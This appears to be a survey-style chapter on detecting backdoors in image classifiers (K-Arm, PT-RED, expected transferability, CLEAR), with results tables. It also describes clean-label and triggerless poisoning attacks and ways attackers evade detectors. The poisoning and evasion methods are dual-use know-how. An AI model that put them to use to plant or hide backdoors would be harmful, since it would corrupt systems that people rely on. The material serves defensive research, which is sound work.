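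K-Arm, their own detector, never drops a class for good once its search has begun. The name comes from a standard problem in statistics, in which a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide after each pull which arm to try next. Here an arm is a search for one patch. A model with N classes has N arms for triggers that work on every source class and N(N−1) for triggers with one source class, which adds up to N². The program gives each arm two rounds of optimisation. After that it mostly continues with the arm that has the highest value of

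(reduction in mask size so far) / (time spent) + β / (current mask size)

with β set to 100,000. (The paper prints the subtraction in the first term the other way round, which would reward a mask for growing.) The first term matters most early on, when the masks are large and shrink quickly, and the second takes over later. In 30% of rounds the program picks an arm at random, so a target class with a bad start still gets another chance.

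For a model with 1,000 classes, even two rounds for each of a million arms would take too long, so Shen and colleagues screen the arms first. Training on the attacker's mislabelled images makes the network associate ordinary features of the source classes with the target class, which tends to raise the target's logit slightly even on clean images. For triggers that work on every class, K-Arm therefore keeps only the classes whose logit is among the highest 25% on at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet this reduced 1,000 arms to 20 with no loss of accuracy.

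K-Arm also has a check for clean classes with small masks. In one clean model, a small pattern made the model classify images of one traffic sign as another. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign, and the two signs already looked alike. An equally small pattern made the model classify the second sign as the first. A backdoor usually works in only one direction, because the attacker trains the model to classify the source class as the target but not the reverse. K-Arm therefore runs the search both ways and favours pairs for which one direction is much easier than the other. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation from Purdue University, compares features in a related way to distinguish complex injected triggers from natural ones.

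Shen and colleagues tested the detectors on models from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The models classify artificial traffic signs placed on photographs of streets, and the triggers in this comparison were single-colour polygons. The table shows the share of models that each detector judged correctly in the first four rounds. K-Arm ran without its screening and two-way check in round 1.

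| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Seconds per model, rounds 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | – | – | – | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 71% | 51% | 58% | 55% | 3,210–3,708 |
| ABS | 67% | 62% | 71% | 79% | 525–1,527 |
| TABOR | 80% | 55% | 60% | 60% | over 30,000 |
| K-Arm | 90% | 89% | 91% | 89% | 204–341 |

These percentages make the weaker detectors look better than they are. About half of the competition's models had a backdoor, but Shen and colleagues left out those with colour filters as triggers and kept all the clean ones. A detector that labelled every model clean would therefore have been right more than half the time in the rounds with filters. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one,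 so guessing gives 0.5. In rounds 2 to 4, ABS had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.57 and K-Arm had 0.89 to 0.91.

Most of K-Arm's advantage in accuracy over the older methods came from its flexible choice of arms and its two-way check. The flexible choice of arms alone gave an average accuracy of 79% in rounds 2 to 4. Screening left accuracy almost unchanged at 78% but cut the time per model from 1,773 to 138 seconds, and the two-way check raised accuracy to 89%. Small natural patterns were evidently a large source of error. According to Shen and colleagues, searching every class to the end increased this error because it finds more of these patterns in clean classes.

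The detectors ranked differently on ImageNet, where Shen and colleagues tested seven models with Trojan Attack patches and seven clean ones. ABS and the best version of K-Arm both judged all 14 correctly, but ABS took about 80 minutes per model and K-Arm took less than four minutes. Neural Cleanse judged 71% correctly and needed about 60 hours. ABS and K-Arm also made no mistakes on the seven clean models and six models whose triggers had a single source class, but these triggers took much longer to find. ABS needed about four and a half days per model and K-Arm about an hour.

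K-Arm replaces the outlier test with a fixed limit, reporting a backdoor if the smallest mask has an L1 norm below 300, or 350 on ImageNet. The result no longer depends on the other classes, so one backdoor cannot prevent another in the same model from being detected. But the limit assumes a certain absolute patch size, and Shen and colleagues studied its effect on 40 competition models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender with a single suspect model has no such set to test on. Cheng and colleagues' 2023 scanners replace a hand-picked limit with a range learned from captured triggers.

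In about a tenth of the backdoored models, the target class never had the smallest mask, however long the search ran. An attacker can also try to evade the screening step. Shen and colleagues trained models with a penalty on the target class's logit for clean images, to hide the signal that the screening uses. K-Arm detected 70% of the backdoored models at one penalty strength and 40% at a higher one. The models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% at the first strength and 65.5% at the second, which a user would probably notice.

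*Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) used a trained classifier instead of a search. The method learns a set of input patterns, feeds them to the suspect model, and classifies the model from the resulting logits. It reached an AUC of 0.94 or more on four standard datasets. When Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 TrojAI models and tested it on 100 others, the AUC was 0.59, though it needed only a tenth of a second per model. They suspect that it overfitted to the training models, whose triggers had little in common with those in the test models, and that differences in classes between models also reduced its accuracy.

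### Fixing the size and counting the images

Neural Cleanse fixes the share of images that a pattern must flip and looks for the smallest mask that manages it. Xiang and colleagues, whose paper contains the tennis ball attack, do the reverse. They fix the size of the patch and measure how many images it can flip. For each source class s and target class t, their detector works as follows:

1. Place a square of w×w pixels in the top left corner of every clean image of class s.
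2. Search for the colours inside the square that give class t the highest total probability across these images.
3. Record the share of the images that the model now assigns to t. This is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction.
4. Repeat the search for several widths and average the results.

The defender then takes the class pair with the highest average and reports a backdoor if that average exceeds a threshold. The search is easier than that of Neural Cleanse because it has no mask to find and no λ to tune. It also treats each source class separately, so it does not matter how many the attacker chose. However, the method needs a separate search for each pair of source and target classes at each width. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, Xiang and colleagues used widths from 3 to 7, which requires 450 searches for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 49,500 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

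The square can sit in an arbitrary corner because the network learns to respond to a visible trigger in any position if the attacker places it wherever it suits each training image. The square can also be small, because the network responds to parts of the trigger. When Xiang and colleagues cropped a bug-shaped trigger to 36% of its size, it still fooled the model on 73.2% of images. A pattern of bullet holes cropped in the same way fooled it on only 20.7%, but the detector's search can find a better fragment than the centre of the trigger. Searching for a fragment lets the detector handle large or scattered triggers, whose full masks would not look small.

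The square must not be too large, however, or the search could draw the target object inside it. Xiang and colleagues limit its width to 22% of the image's width, which is about 5% of the image's area. They argue that a larger trigger would probably look out of place anyway.

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on nine attacks across five datasets. The triggers were objects that suited the scene, such as a rainbow behind an aeroplane, and each attack had a single source class. The attacks succeeded between 84.0% and 99.3% of the time. In all nine cases, any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the backdoored model from a clean model for the same task, and the pair of classes with the highest average was the attacker's real source and target. The detector also caught three further attacks in which all nine classes other than the target were sources. Xiang and colleagues determined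 the range of safe thresholds from the same models they were testing, so a new dataset might need a different threshold.

Neural Cleanse caught only two of the nine attacks, the butterfly and the tennis ball. In both, the trigger worked on almost all images, including those from classes that the attacker had not poisoned. Xiang and colleagues tuned λ by hand for each attack to give the detector its best chance. But they ran the version that searches once per target class, not the pairwise version that its designers had proposed for triggers with few source classes. The comparison shows that the standard version fails on such triggers, as its designers had expected.

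The new detector needs more clean images than ABS does. A pattern that makes a model misclassify five images is much easier to find than one that does so for 200, so with few images the misclassification fraction rises in clean models too. In one of the CIFAR-10 attacks, the gap between the clean and the backdoored model was clear only with more than ten images per class, but a face recognition model showed a large gap with nine.

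An attacker could also put the trigger in the same place every time, but the attack then weakens if the trigger moves. In Xiang and colleagues' test, the poisoned training images always had the butterfly in the bottom left corner. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 47.8% when the butterfly was shifted by one row of pixels, and to 4.1% when it was placed at random. They see this as a reason for attackers to vary the position. That makes sense for a physical object in front of a camera, but someone who edits image files can put the trigger on the same pixels every time. A search confined to the top left corner would probably miss a trigger fixed elsewhere, whereas Neural Cleanse can place its mask anywhere in the image. In the four models that its designers poisoned, the white square was always in the same corner.

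## How do detectors find a faint perturbation?

Xiang and colleagues, who also built the patch detector with the fixed square, look for a faint perturbation by searching for a change with a small norm instead of a small mask. Later comparisons call their detector PT-RED, for post-training reverse-engineering defence.

A tiny change to the pixels is often enough to make a neural network misclassify one image. The detector relies on the fact that, unless the network has a backdoor, a single change usually has to be much larger to make the network misclassify most images of one class as a second class.

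### A search for every pair of classes

For each source class s and target class t, PT-RED looks for the perturbation v with the smallest Euclidean norm that makes the network classify at least a share π of the clean images of s as t. Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8. The number of misclassified images changes in jumps as v changes, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. PT-RED therefore works with the probability of class t, which changes smoothly:

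1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to every clean image of class s and compute the average probability that the network gives to t.
3. Change v by a small step in the direction that raises this average fastest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network classifies at least 80% of the images as t, then record the norm of v.

The search doesn't penalize size, so there is no λ to tune. The perturbation v grows from zero only until it works, so it stays small, though usually not as small as possible. If the steps are too long, v overshoots and its norm is a poor estimate of the size needed.

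Ten classes make 90 source-target pairs, and the detector searches each pair separately. The number of source classes in the attack therefore does not matter, as with the fixed-square detector. An attacker has good reason to use only one source class, since each additional one means more mislabelled images that somebody might notice. Searching by pairs also gives the defender 90 norms to compare instead of ten.

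On CIFAR-10, PT-RED's 90 searches take no more computation than Neural Cleanse's ten. Each step of Neural Cleanse processes images from nine classes, while each step of PT-RED processes images from one, so both methods process the same number of images in total if their searches take equally many steps. In one group of tests, PT-RED averaged 698 seconds per network and Neural Cleanse 912, because patterns that had to flip all nine classes took more steps to find. PT-RED compares less favourably when there are more classes. A network with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs, and PT-RED needs several clean images from every source class, whereas Neural Cleanse needs only a sample drawn from all of them.

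### Ninety norms and one p-value

The defender must now decide whether the smallest of the 90 norms is suspiciously small. PT-RED takes the reciprocal of each norm, r = 1/‖v‖, so that a small norm becomes a large value in the tail of the distribution. It then estimates the null distribution, which is how r is distributed for pairs without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive values with a long right tail.

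The fit should leave out any backdoor pairs, but the defender does not know which they are. If there is only one target class, at most nine of the 90 pairs can have it as their target, so PT-RED sets aside the nine largest reciprocals and fits the curve to the other 81. But in a clean network those nine are ordinary values, and ignoring them would make the tail look too short. PT-RED therefore treats the 81 values as a sample from a gamma distribution truncated at the smallest of the nine, and extends the fitted curve past that point. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 values, the detection rate dropped to between 44% and 52%, because the backdoor pairs had stretched the null distribution.

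Let G(r_max) be the probability, under the null distribution, that a single pair has a reciprocal below the largest one observed. The largest of 90 values is bound to look extreme next to a typical value, so PT-RED compares it with the largest of 90 draws from the null. (Statisticians call a value picked by its rank an order statistic.) If the draws are independent, all 90 fall below r_max with probability G(r_max)⁹⁰, and the p-value is

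p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰

For K classes the exponent is K(K−1), which is 90 for ten classes. Suppose G(r_max) is 0.999, so that only one clean pair in a thousand would have a larger reciprocal. Then p = 1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.086, which is not a detection at the usual threshold of 0.05. If G(r_max) is 0.9999, p is about 0.009 and PT-RED detects a backdoor. p equals 0.05 when G(r_max) is about 0.99943, or when about one clean pair in 1,750 would have a larger reciprocal.

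The exponent corrects for the number of classes, a correction missing from Neural Cleanse's outlier test. With a threshold of 0.05, PT-RED should flag 5% of clean networks however many classes they have. This holds only if the gamma curve fits and the values are independent, and pairs that share a class are probably not independent. In the tests on CIFAR-10, the main version of PT-RED produced no false alarms in 25 clean networks, even at a threshold of 0.2, which should have produced about five. Xiang and colleagues found that clean networks had fewer values in the tail than the gamma curve predicts.

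*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a variant that sets pairs aside by class instead of by size. For each class c, it leaves out the pairs with c as the target, fits the null distribution to the rest, and computes a p-value for the largest value it left out. It then takes the smallest of these p-values, p_min, and corrects for having tested K classes:

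p = 1 − (1 − p_min)ᴷ

With ten classes, detection at the 0.05 level requires p_min to be below about 0.005. When c is the attacker's target, this removes all the backdoor pairs at once. It does not shorten the tail, because it does not pick out the largest values.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Xiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, 25 in each of four groups. The first group had a trigger that changed four randomly chosen pixels, each in one colour channel, with a norm of 0.6. Two groups had a chessboard pattern that raised every second pixel by about 1.3 on a 0–255 scale, giving a norm of 0.2. The last group was clean. For attacks with a single source class, the attacker added 1,000 pictures of cars labelled as trucks. For attacks with nine source classes, the attacker added 100 pictures from each. The average attack success rate was at least 97% in every attacked group, and accuracy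 on clean images stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the clean networks' accuracy.

The defender had 100 clean images per class. The table shows how many networks in each group PT-RED and Neural Cleanse judged correctly.

| Networks (25 in each group) | PT-RED | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| four pixels, one source class | 23 | 9 |
| chessboard, one source class | 23 | 4 |
| chessboard, nine source classes | 25 | 25 |
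| clean | 25 | 21 |

PT-RED was credited with a detection only if it identified a correct source class as well as the target, while Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target. Judged on the target alone, PT-RED caught all 25 single-source chessboard attacks. Its errors about the source arose because a network trained to misclassify cars with the trigger often misclassifies images of other classes with it too, which Xiang and colleagues call collateral damage. Whenever PT-RED chose the wrong source, the trigger also worked on more than 88% of images from the class it chose.

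Neural Cleanse detected every chessboard attack with nine source classes, so its failures on the other chessboard attacks came from their number of source classes. Xiang and colleagues again ran its standard search, with λ set in advance, instead of the pairwise version. The four false alarms in 25 clean networks (16%) are close to the 20% expected from the outlier test with ten classes.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar test in their review, with 25 clean networks and 25 that had a backdoor triggered by a chessboard pattern, which raised the affected pixels by 1/255. PT-RED detected all 25 attacks and raised no false alarms. It correctly identified the source and target classes in 23 attacks and only the target in the other two. The table's result for single-source chessboards is almost the same and comes from the same research group and nearly the same set-up, so this test adds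 little independent evidence. It also included too few clean networks to settle the false positive rate. If the true rate were 11%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 25 networks.

PT-RED can detect a backdoor even when the attacker's trigger is stronger than the perturbations it looks for. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 more networks with a chessboard trigger of norm 1.2, about the average size of the perturbation that the search needed for pairs without a backdoor (1.24). PT-RED detected all 25. The perturbations it found for the backdoor pairs were also chessboards, but their average norm was only 0.10, because the networks had learned to respond to much weaker versions of the trigger. Like Neural Cleanse, the search finds only what is enough to set off the backdoor. For one four-pixel trigger, it mostly changed the area around one of the pixels.

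PT-RED also needed few clean images. It detected more than 80% of the four-pixel attacks with ten images per class, and the rate levelled off above 25 images per class. The choice of π made a moderate difference, but the detection rate was at least 80% for every value from 0.4 to 0.9.

Similar classes can make a clean network look backdoored. If the network already classifies many images of s as t, the search has fewer images left to flip and stops at a smaller norm. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues record how the share of misclassified images grows with the norm during the search. They fit a curve to estimate how large a perturbation would have caused the initial confusion, and add that amount to the final norm. The correction raised the number of four-pixel attacks caught from 23 to 24. It does not help when two classes lie close together but the network rarely confuses them, and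 Xiang and colleagues leave that case open. Their method also isn't meant for visible objects such as the tennis ball, and for patches they had to search the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

### When there are too few classes to compare

PT-RED needs enough ordinary class pairs to estimate how their perturbation norms are distributed. A classifier that diagnoses a disease as present or absent has only two pairs, so PT-RED would set one aside and have to fit a distribution to the other's norm. The median absolute deviation test also fails with two pairs, because two numbers are always equally far from their median and both get an anomaly index of 0.67, whatever their sizes.

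PT-RED can also fail with more classes if a network has several backdoors. With five classes, it sets aside the four largest of 20 reciprocals, which is enough for one target class. Two target classes can produce eight backdoor pairs, so the reciprocals for at least four of them would end up in the null distribution. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, tested this on ten five-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. PT-RED detected all ten networks that had one backdoor and none of the ten that had two.

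They compare images within a class instead of comparing classes. Suppose a classifier has classes 0 and 1, and the defender wants to know whether class 1 is the target of a backdoor. The defender takes a clean image of class 0 and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network classify it as 1, then adds the same perturbation to other images of class 0 and counts how many also change class. In a clean network, the perturbation exploits details of the image it was made for and seldom works on others. In a backdoored network, it tends to resemble the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. The average share of other images that change class is called the expected transferability (ET).

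The exact definition of ET allows for a search that misses the smallest perturbation. Let V(x) be the set of perturbations that make the network misclassify x and whose norm is within a small ε of the smallest norm that does so. The perturbation for x transfers to another image y if some perturbation in V(x) also makes the network misclassify y. ET is the probability that this happens for two images drawn at random from the same class.

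### Why the threshold is one half

ET needs no null distribution because Xiang and colleagues use the same threshold, ½, for every network. It comes from a symmetry between the two images. Let P_MT be the probability that the perturbations transfer in both directions, and P_NT the probability that they transfer in neither. In all other cases they transfer in one direction only, and each direction is equally likely because both images come from the same distribution. Therefore

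ET = P_MT + ½(1 − P_MT − P_NT) = ½ + ½(P_MT − P_NT)

ET is above ½ exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither. If transfer in both directions has probability 0.05 and transfer in neither has probability 0.75, as might happen in a clean network, ET is 0.15. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02, ET is 0.94.

The formula holds for any classifier, but using ½ as a threshold also requires assuming that P_NT is larger than P_MT in clean networks and smaller in backdoored ones. Xiang and colleagues support the assumption about clean networks with an experiment on six datasets, using one clean network for each dataset and 50 pairs of images for each network. For each pair, they compared the smallest perturbation that flipped both images together with the larger of the two perturbations that flipped the images separately. The joint perturbation was usually larger,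 which suggests that neither of the separate ones would have worked on both images.

They also prove that P_MT approaches zero as ε does. Suppose the network misclassifies x only if the perturbation's norm is at least 0.5, and y only if it is at least 0.6. The smallest perturbation for x is then too weak for y, so if the search is exact, transfer can only go from y to x. Two images almost never need exactly the same norm, so transfer in both directions almost never happens, and ET cannot exceed ½.

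This proof also applies to backdoored networks, so with a perfect search ET would stay at or below ½ in those too, and the detector would miss every attack. The detector works because real searches overshoot slightly. In a backdoored network, all the source images need about the same small change, so a slight excess is enough to make one image's perturbation work on the others. In a clean network, the excess makes little difference because different images need different changes. Xiang and colleagues prove that ET is exactly 1 in the extreme case where the trigger works on every image of the class and its norm is no more than ε. The threshold is the same for every network, but the result still depends on the step size of the search, which controls the overshoot. Xiang and colleagues use small steps and suggest choosing the step size from the norms of the resulting perturbations.

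In theory, a clean classifier can have an ET of exactly ½. For example, the images of a class might all lie on a line, at different distances from the boundary with the other class. A perturbation just large enough to move one image across the boundary also moves every nearer image across, but is too small for any farther one. In every pair of images, then, only the farther image's perturbation works on the other. Xiang and colleagues prove that ½ is the highest possible ET for a clean classifier in a simplified model that includes this case.

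### Running the test for additive and patch triggers

In the main experiments, the defender had 20 clean images per class. For each image, the program does the following:

1. Search for a small perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image, from a random starting point.
2. Add the perturbation to the other 19 images of the class and note which of them the network now misclassifies.
3. Repeat with new starting points until four searches in a row add no new image to the list.
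4. Divide the number of images on the list by 19.

The program averages these shares over the 20 images to estimate ET. If the estimate exceeds ½, the program reports the other class as the target of a backdoor.

For patch triggers, only the search changes. The program uses the optimisation from Neural Cleanse to find the patch with the smallest mask that changes the image's predicted class, then pastes it onto the other images. The symmetry argument does not depend on how the trigger enters the image, so the threshold is still ½. Since the defender does not know which type of trigger the attacker used, Xiang and colleagues suggest running both searches.

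They tested the method on two-class tasks made from six image datasets, with 45 from CIFAR-10 and 20 from each of the others. Many of the attacked networks had two backdoors, one aimed at each class, and a detection counted only if the program found every target. The first two columns of results show how many attacked networks the program caught when its search matched the trigger.

| Dataset | Additive attacks caught | Patch attacks caught | False alarms, additive search | False alarms, patch search |
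|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| STL-10 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 of 20 | – | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| MNIST | 20 of 20 | – | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The method caught 94% of the additive attacks and 98% of the patches. In one of the attacks it missed, the search had found a perturbation that did not look like the trigger and so did not transfer. Running both searches would have wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean networks, or about 10%, all because of the patch search. Xiang and colleagues suspect that some classes have a distinctive feature small enough to fit in a patch, and that such a patch makes a network assign many images to that class even without a backdoor. K-Arm's designers had the same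 problem with traffic signs.

Mask sizes and perturbation norms also separated backdoor targets from other classes within a single dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. For example, masks were larger for 96 by 96 pixel images than for 32 by 32 pixel images. Only ET had a range of thresholds that worked for all six datasets.

The test also works with very few images. On the CIFAR-10 tasks with additive triggers, two images per class were enough to catch about 80% of the attacks with fewer than 10% false alarms. For handwritten digits, Xiang and colleagues used no real images. They started from a nearly blank image and changed it until the network assigned it to the desired class with probability above 0.9. The resulting images did not look like digits, but the test missed only one target class in 20 attacked networks.

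With more than two classes, the program treats all classes except the suspected target as one large class. On the five-class tasks where PT-RED missed every network with two backdoors, ET detected all of those networks and all ten networks with one backdoor. It raised no false alarms on ten clean networks. On the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets, the highest ET of any class was between 0.65 and 0.99 in nine networks with one to three backdoors, and at most 0.27 in three clean networks.

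In the worst case, the computation grows with the cube of the number of classes and the square of the number of images per class. On CIFAR-100, Xiang and colleagues used only one image per class, but they still had to test 99 images against each of 100 possible targets. That makes 9,900 combinations, the same as the number of pairs in PT-RED, and most combinations need several searches.

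## What can be detected when the attack has no trigger?

Detectors for patches and faint perturbations look for a single change that makes the model misclassify many images. In a no-trigger attack, also called a sample-targeted attack, the attacker picks one image in advance and makes the trained model misclassify it without altering the image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants a security system to classify his suitcase as safe. He alters a small part of the training set, and the system works normally except on that suitcase.

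In an attack with no trigger, the attacker does not have to change the input at test time. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email, which the retailer cannot edit. But the attack works only on the one or few inputs the attacker chose, whereas a trigger works on inputs the attacker has never seen.

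### Correctly labelled images that mislead the network

The simplest method is to add the chosen image to the training set with the wrong label and let the network memorise it, but anyone who checks the labels could notice a car labelled as a cat. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this problem by making faint changes to ordinary training images, which all keep their correct labels. He does not need access to the labelling process, since he can put the altered images online and wait for somebody to collect them.

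Shafahi and colleagues based their attack on feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain aeroplane as a frog. He changes the pixels of a frog picture slightly, so that it still looks like a frog but the network computes almost the same features for it as for the aeroplane. People label the picture as a frog, so the network learns to assign those features to the frog class and classifies the aeroplane as a frog too.

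This works very well in transfer learning, where the trainer trains only the last layer of a pretrained network for a new task. In a test with dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues needed only one altered image in a training set of about 1,800. They targeted 1,099 different images and succeeded every time, while average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They note that the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the altered one.

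The attack is harder when the victim retrains all the layers, because the early layers then change so that the altered frog has the features of a frog again, and the network still classifies the aeroplane correctly. To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 altered images, each containing a faint trace of the chosen image. This made a small CIFAR-10 network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

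Feature collision also depends on the attacker knowing how the victim's network computes its features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several altered images in several networks at once. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, can also target several photographs of the same object.

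*Witches' Brew* uses gradients instead of features. At each training step, the gradient of the loss determines how the network's parameters change. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the chosen image with the wrong label would. This works even if the victim trains the whole network from scratch. When Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, against 1.25% for feature collision in the same set-up. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, it succeeded 80% of the time with one image in 2,000 altered. On a standard benchmark with fainter changes, it succeeded 45% of the time when the victim used the kind of network the altered images were designed for, but only 8% when the victim used a different kind.

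Such averages hide large differences between images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the same gradient method to attack 100 pictures of aeroplanes, trying each of the nine other classes as the target. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Images that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were usually harder to attack.

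### Is it a backdoor?

*Neural Cleanse* defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that causes unexpected behaviour if and only if somebody adds a specific trigger to the input. If an attacker teaches a network to label one picture of Barack Obama as Bill Gates, the paper calls this adversarial poisoning, not a backdoor. *CLEAR* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) calls the same kind of attack a "sample-targeted backdoor". Shafahi and colleagues also use the word "backdoor", but in quotation marks, and Geiping and colleagues write that their attack in effect creates a backdoor that only one image triggers. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) calls such attacks "triggerless" and uses "backdoor" only for attacks with a trigger.

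What it means for a detector to find no backdoor depends on how a backdoor is defined. If a network misclassifies only the attacker's suitcase, it has no backdoor by the definition in *Neural Cleanse*, and a detector built on that definition is right to pass it, even though the security system's owner would want to know about the misclassification.

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) uses "triggerless" in another sense, for a backdoor that activates by chance. The attack relies on dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. An attacker who controls the training teaches the network to predict the target class whenever one particular neuron is off, then leaves dropout on in the finished network at a rate of 0.1%. Any input then has about a one in a thousand chance of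 activating the backdoor each time it is submitted, so the attacker submits the same input until it does.

At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 500 attempts, 78% after 1,500 and 92% after 2,500. Salem and colleagues measured success rates of 46%, 80% and 92% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who also sets the network's random seed and counts the queries can predict when the backdoor will activate and needs only one attempt. Salem and colleagues write that existing defences cannot stop the attack because those defences look for triggers. A defender who has the network can instead check whether dropout is still on and switch it off, which should keep the backdoor from activating.

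A semantic backdoor responds to a feature that is already in the scene. For example, a network might misclassify every green car. Nobody has to edit the image, but the green paint still acts as a trigger because it works on many inputs. A defender whose clean images include green cars would see the errors. Usage varies, however. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) gives an object laid over the image as an example of a semantic trigger, although the attacker has to add that object. The paper also calls its own attack triggerless, even though the attack transforms the input, apparently because it exploits biases that the model already has and plants nothing new. "Trigger" has a broader meaning for language models, where it can be several strings spread over a conversation, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out.

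### Why the other detectors find nothing

A sample-targeted attack has no shared pattern for trigger inversion to find. It changes the network's prediction for one image, which the defender probably does not have, and leaves nearly all its other predictions unchanged. The smallest pattern that makes the network assign images to the target class should therefore be about as large as in a clean network.

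A pattern that turned every image into the chosen one would exploit the attack, but the penalty on size rules it out. Searching each pair of classes separately, as PT-RED does, would not help either, because the attack affects only one image of the source class.

Zhu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, ABS, STRIP and GangSweep on several hundred networks with sample-targeted attacks, and none of the detectors caught any of the attacks. Neural Cleanse and GangSweep, which uses a generative network to search for triggers, found only patterns like the universal perturbations that clean networks also have. ABS failed because the attacks hardly raised the highest activations of the hidden neurons. STRIP failed because the chosen image is an ordinary picture with no strong trigger to survive the blending.

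Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged some clean CIFAR-10 networks in the PT-RED experiments, so its score of zero is lower than chance should produce. Zhu and colleagues probably did not count an alarm for the wrong class as a detection.

### Searching for pockets

CLEAR, Zhu and colleagues' own detector, needs access to the trained network, including its internal features, and a small set of clean images. It does not need the training data or the chosen image.

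The method assumes that the chosen image still has features like those of its true class. To give this image the wrong label without misclassifying the images around it, the network must bend its decision boundary to create a small "pocket" of the target class inside the source class. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on points that form a spiral. The clean network has a smooth boundary, while the attacked one has a pocket around the mislabelled point.

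CLEAR searches for a pocket between each source class s and each possible target class t:

1. Take 50 clean images that the network confidently and correctly assigns to s, and compute their features.
2. Pick five of these feature vectors at random as anchors, and compute their average, which is the centre.
3. Move the anchors until the network assigns all five to s but assigns the centre to t.
4. Repeat the search with new anchors, up to about ten times.
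5. Report a backdoor if more than half of the searches succeed.

The search moves the feature vectors directly and never has to construct an image. In step 3, it minimises

L = L_p + L_c + (α/5) Σᵢ ‖φᵢ − φ_c‖²

where φᵢ is the ith anchor and φ_c is the centre. L_p is low when the network assigns the anchors to s, and L_c is low when it assigns the centre to t. The last term keeps the anchors close together, and α sets how much this matters. Without it, the search could place anchors on opposite sides of a large region that really belongs to class t.

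The search can only work on features that still have to pass through a nonlinear step. A linear output layer divides the features it receives into convex regions, so the average of five points from one region always lies in that region, and no pocket can exist there even in an attacked network. For networks with a single fully connected layer, Zhu and colleagues take the features from before the last convolutional block, which meet this condition. But class regions at that layer need not be convex in clean networks either, so the search might also find pockets in those.

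Zhu and colleagues attacked ten images for each attack and type of network. The table shows the share of attacked networks that CLEAR detected.

| Attack | Images | Only last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| mislabelled copy | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| feature collision | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.0% |
| convex polytope | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope, one image | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 95.7% |
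| Bullseye Polytope, several views | cars | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| mislabelled copy | ImageNet, ten classes | 95% | 60% |
| Bullseye Polytope, one image | ImageNet, ten classes | 95% | 80% |

These rates are hard to interpret because the main paper gives no false positive rate. A detector that reported a backdoor in every network would score 100% throughout the table. Zhu and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, since repairing a clean network barely affects its accuracy. This argument, like the similar one for Neural Cleanse, does not help a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the network.

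The repairs provide some evidence that CLEAR finds real pockets. Zhu and colleagues gave the centres of the pockets their correct labels and trained the network on them for five epochs, together with some clean images. On CIFAR-10 networks with all layers retrained, this reduced the success rate of the single-image Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 8.6%. Training on clean images alone reduced it only to 48.6%, so the points that CLEAR found must have contained information about the attack that ordinary images lacked. But 40% of the CIFAR-10 networks that had learned a mislabelled image with all layers retrained still misclassified it after the repair, despite the paper's claim that the repair protects over 90% of networks against all the attacks.

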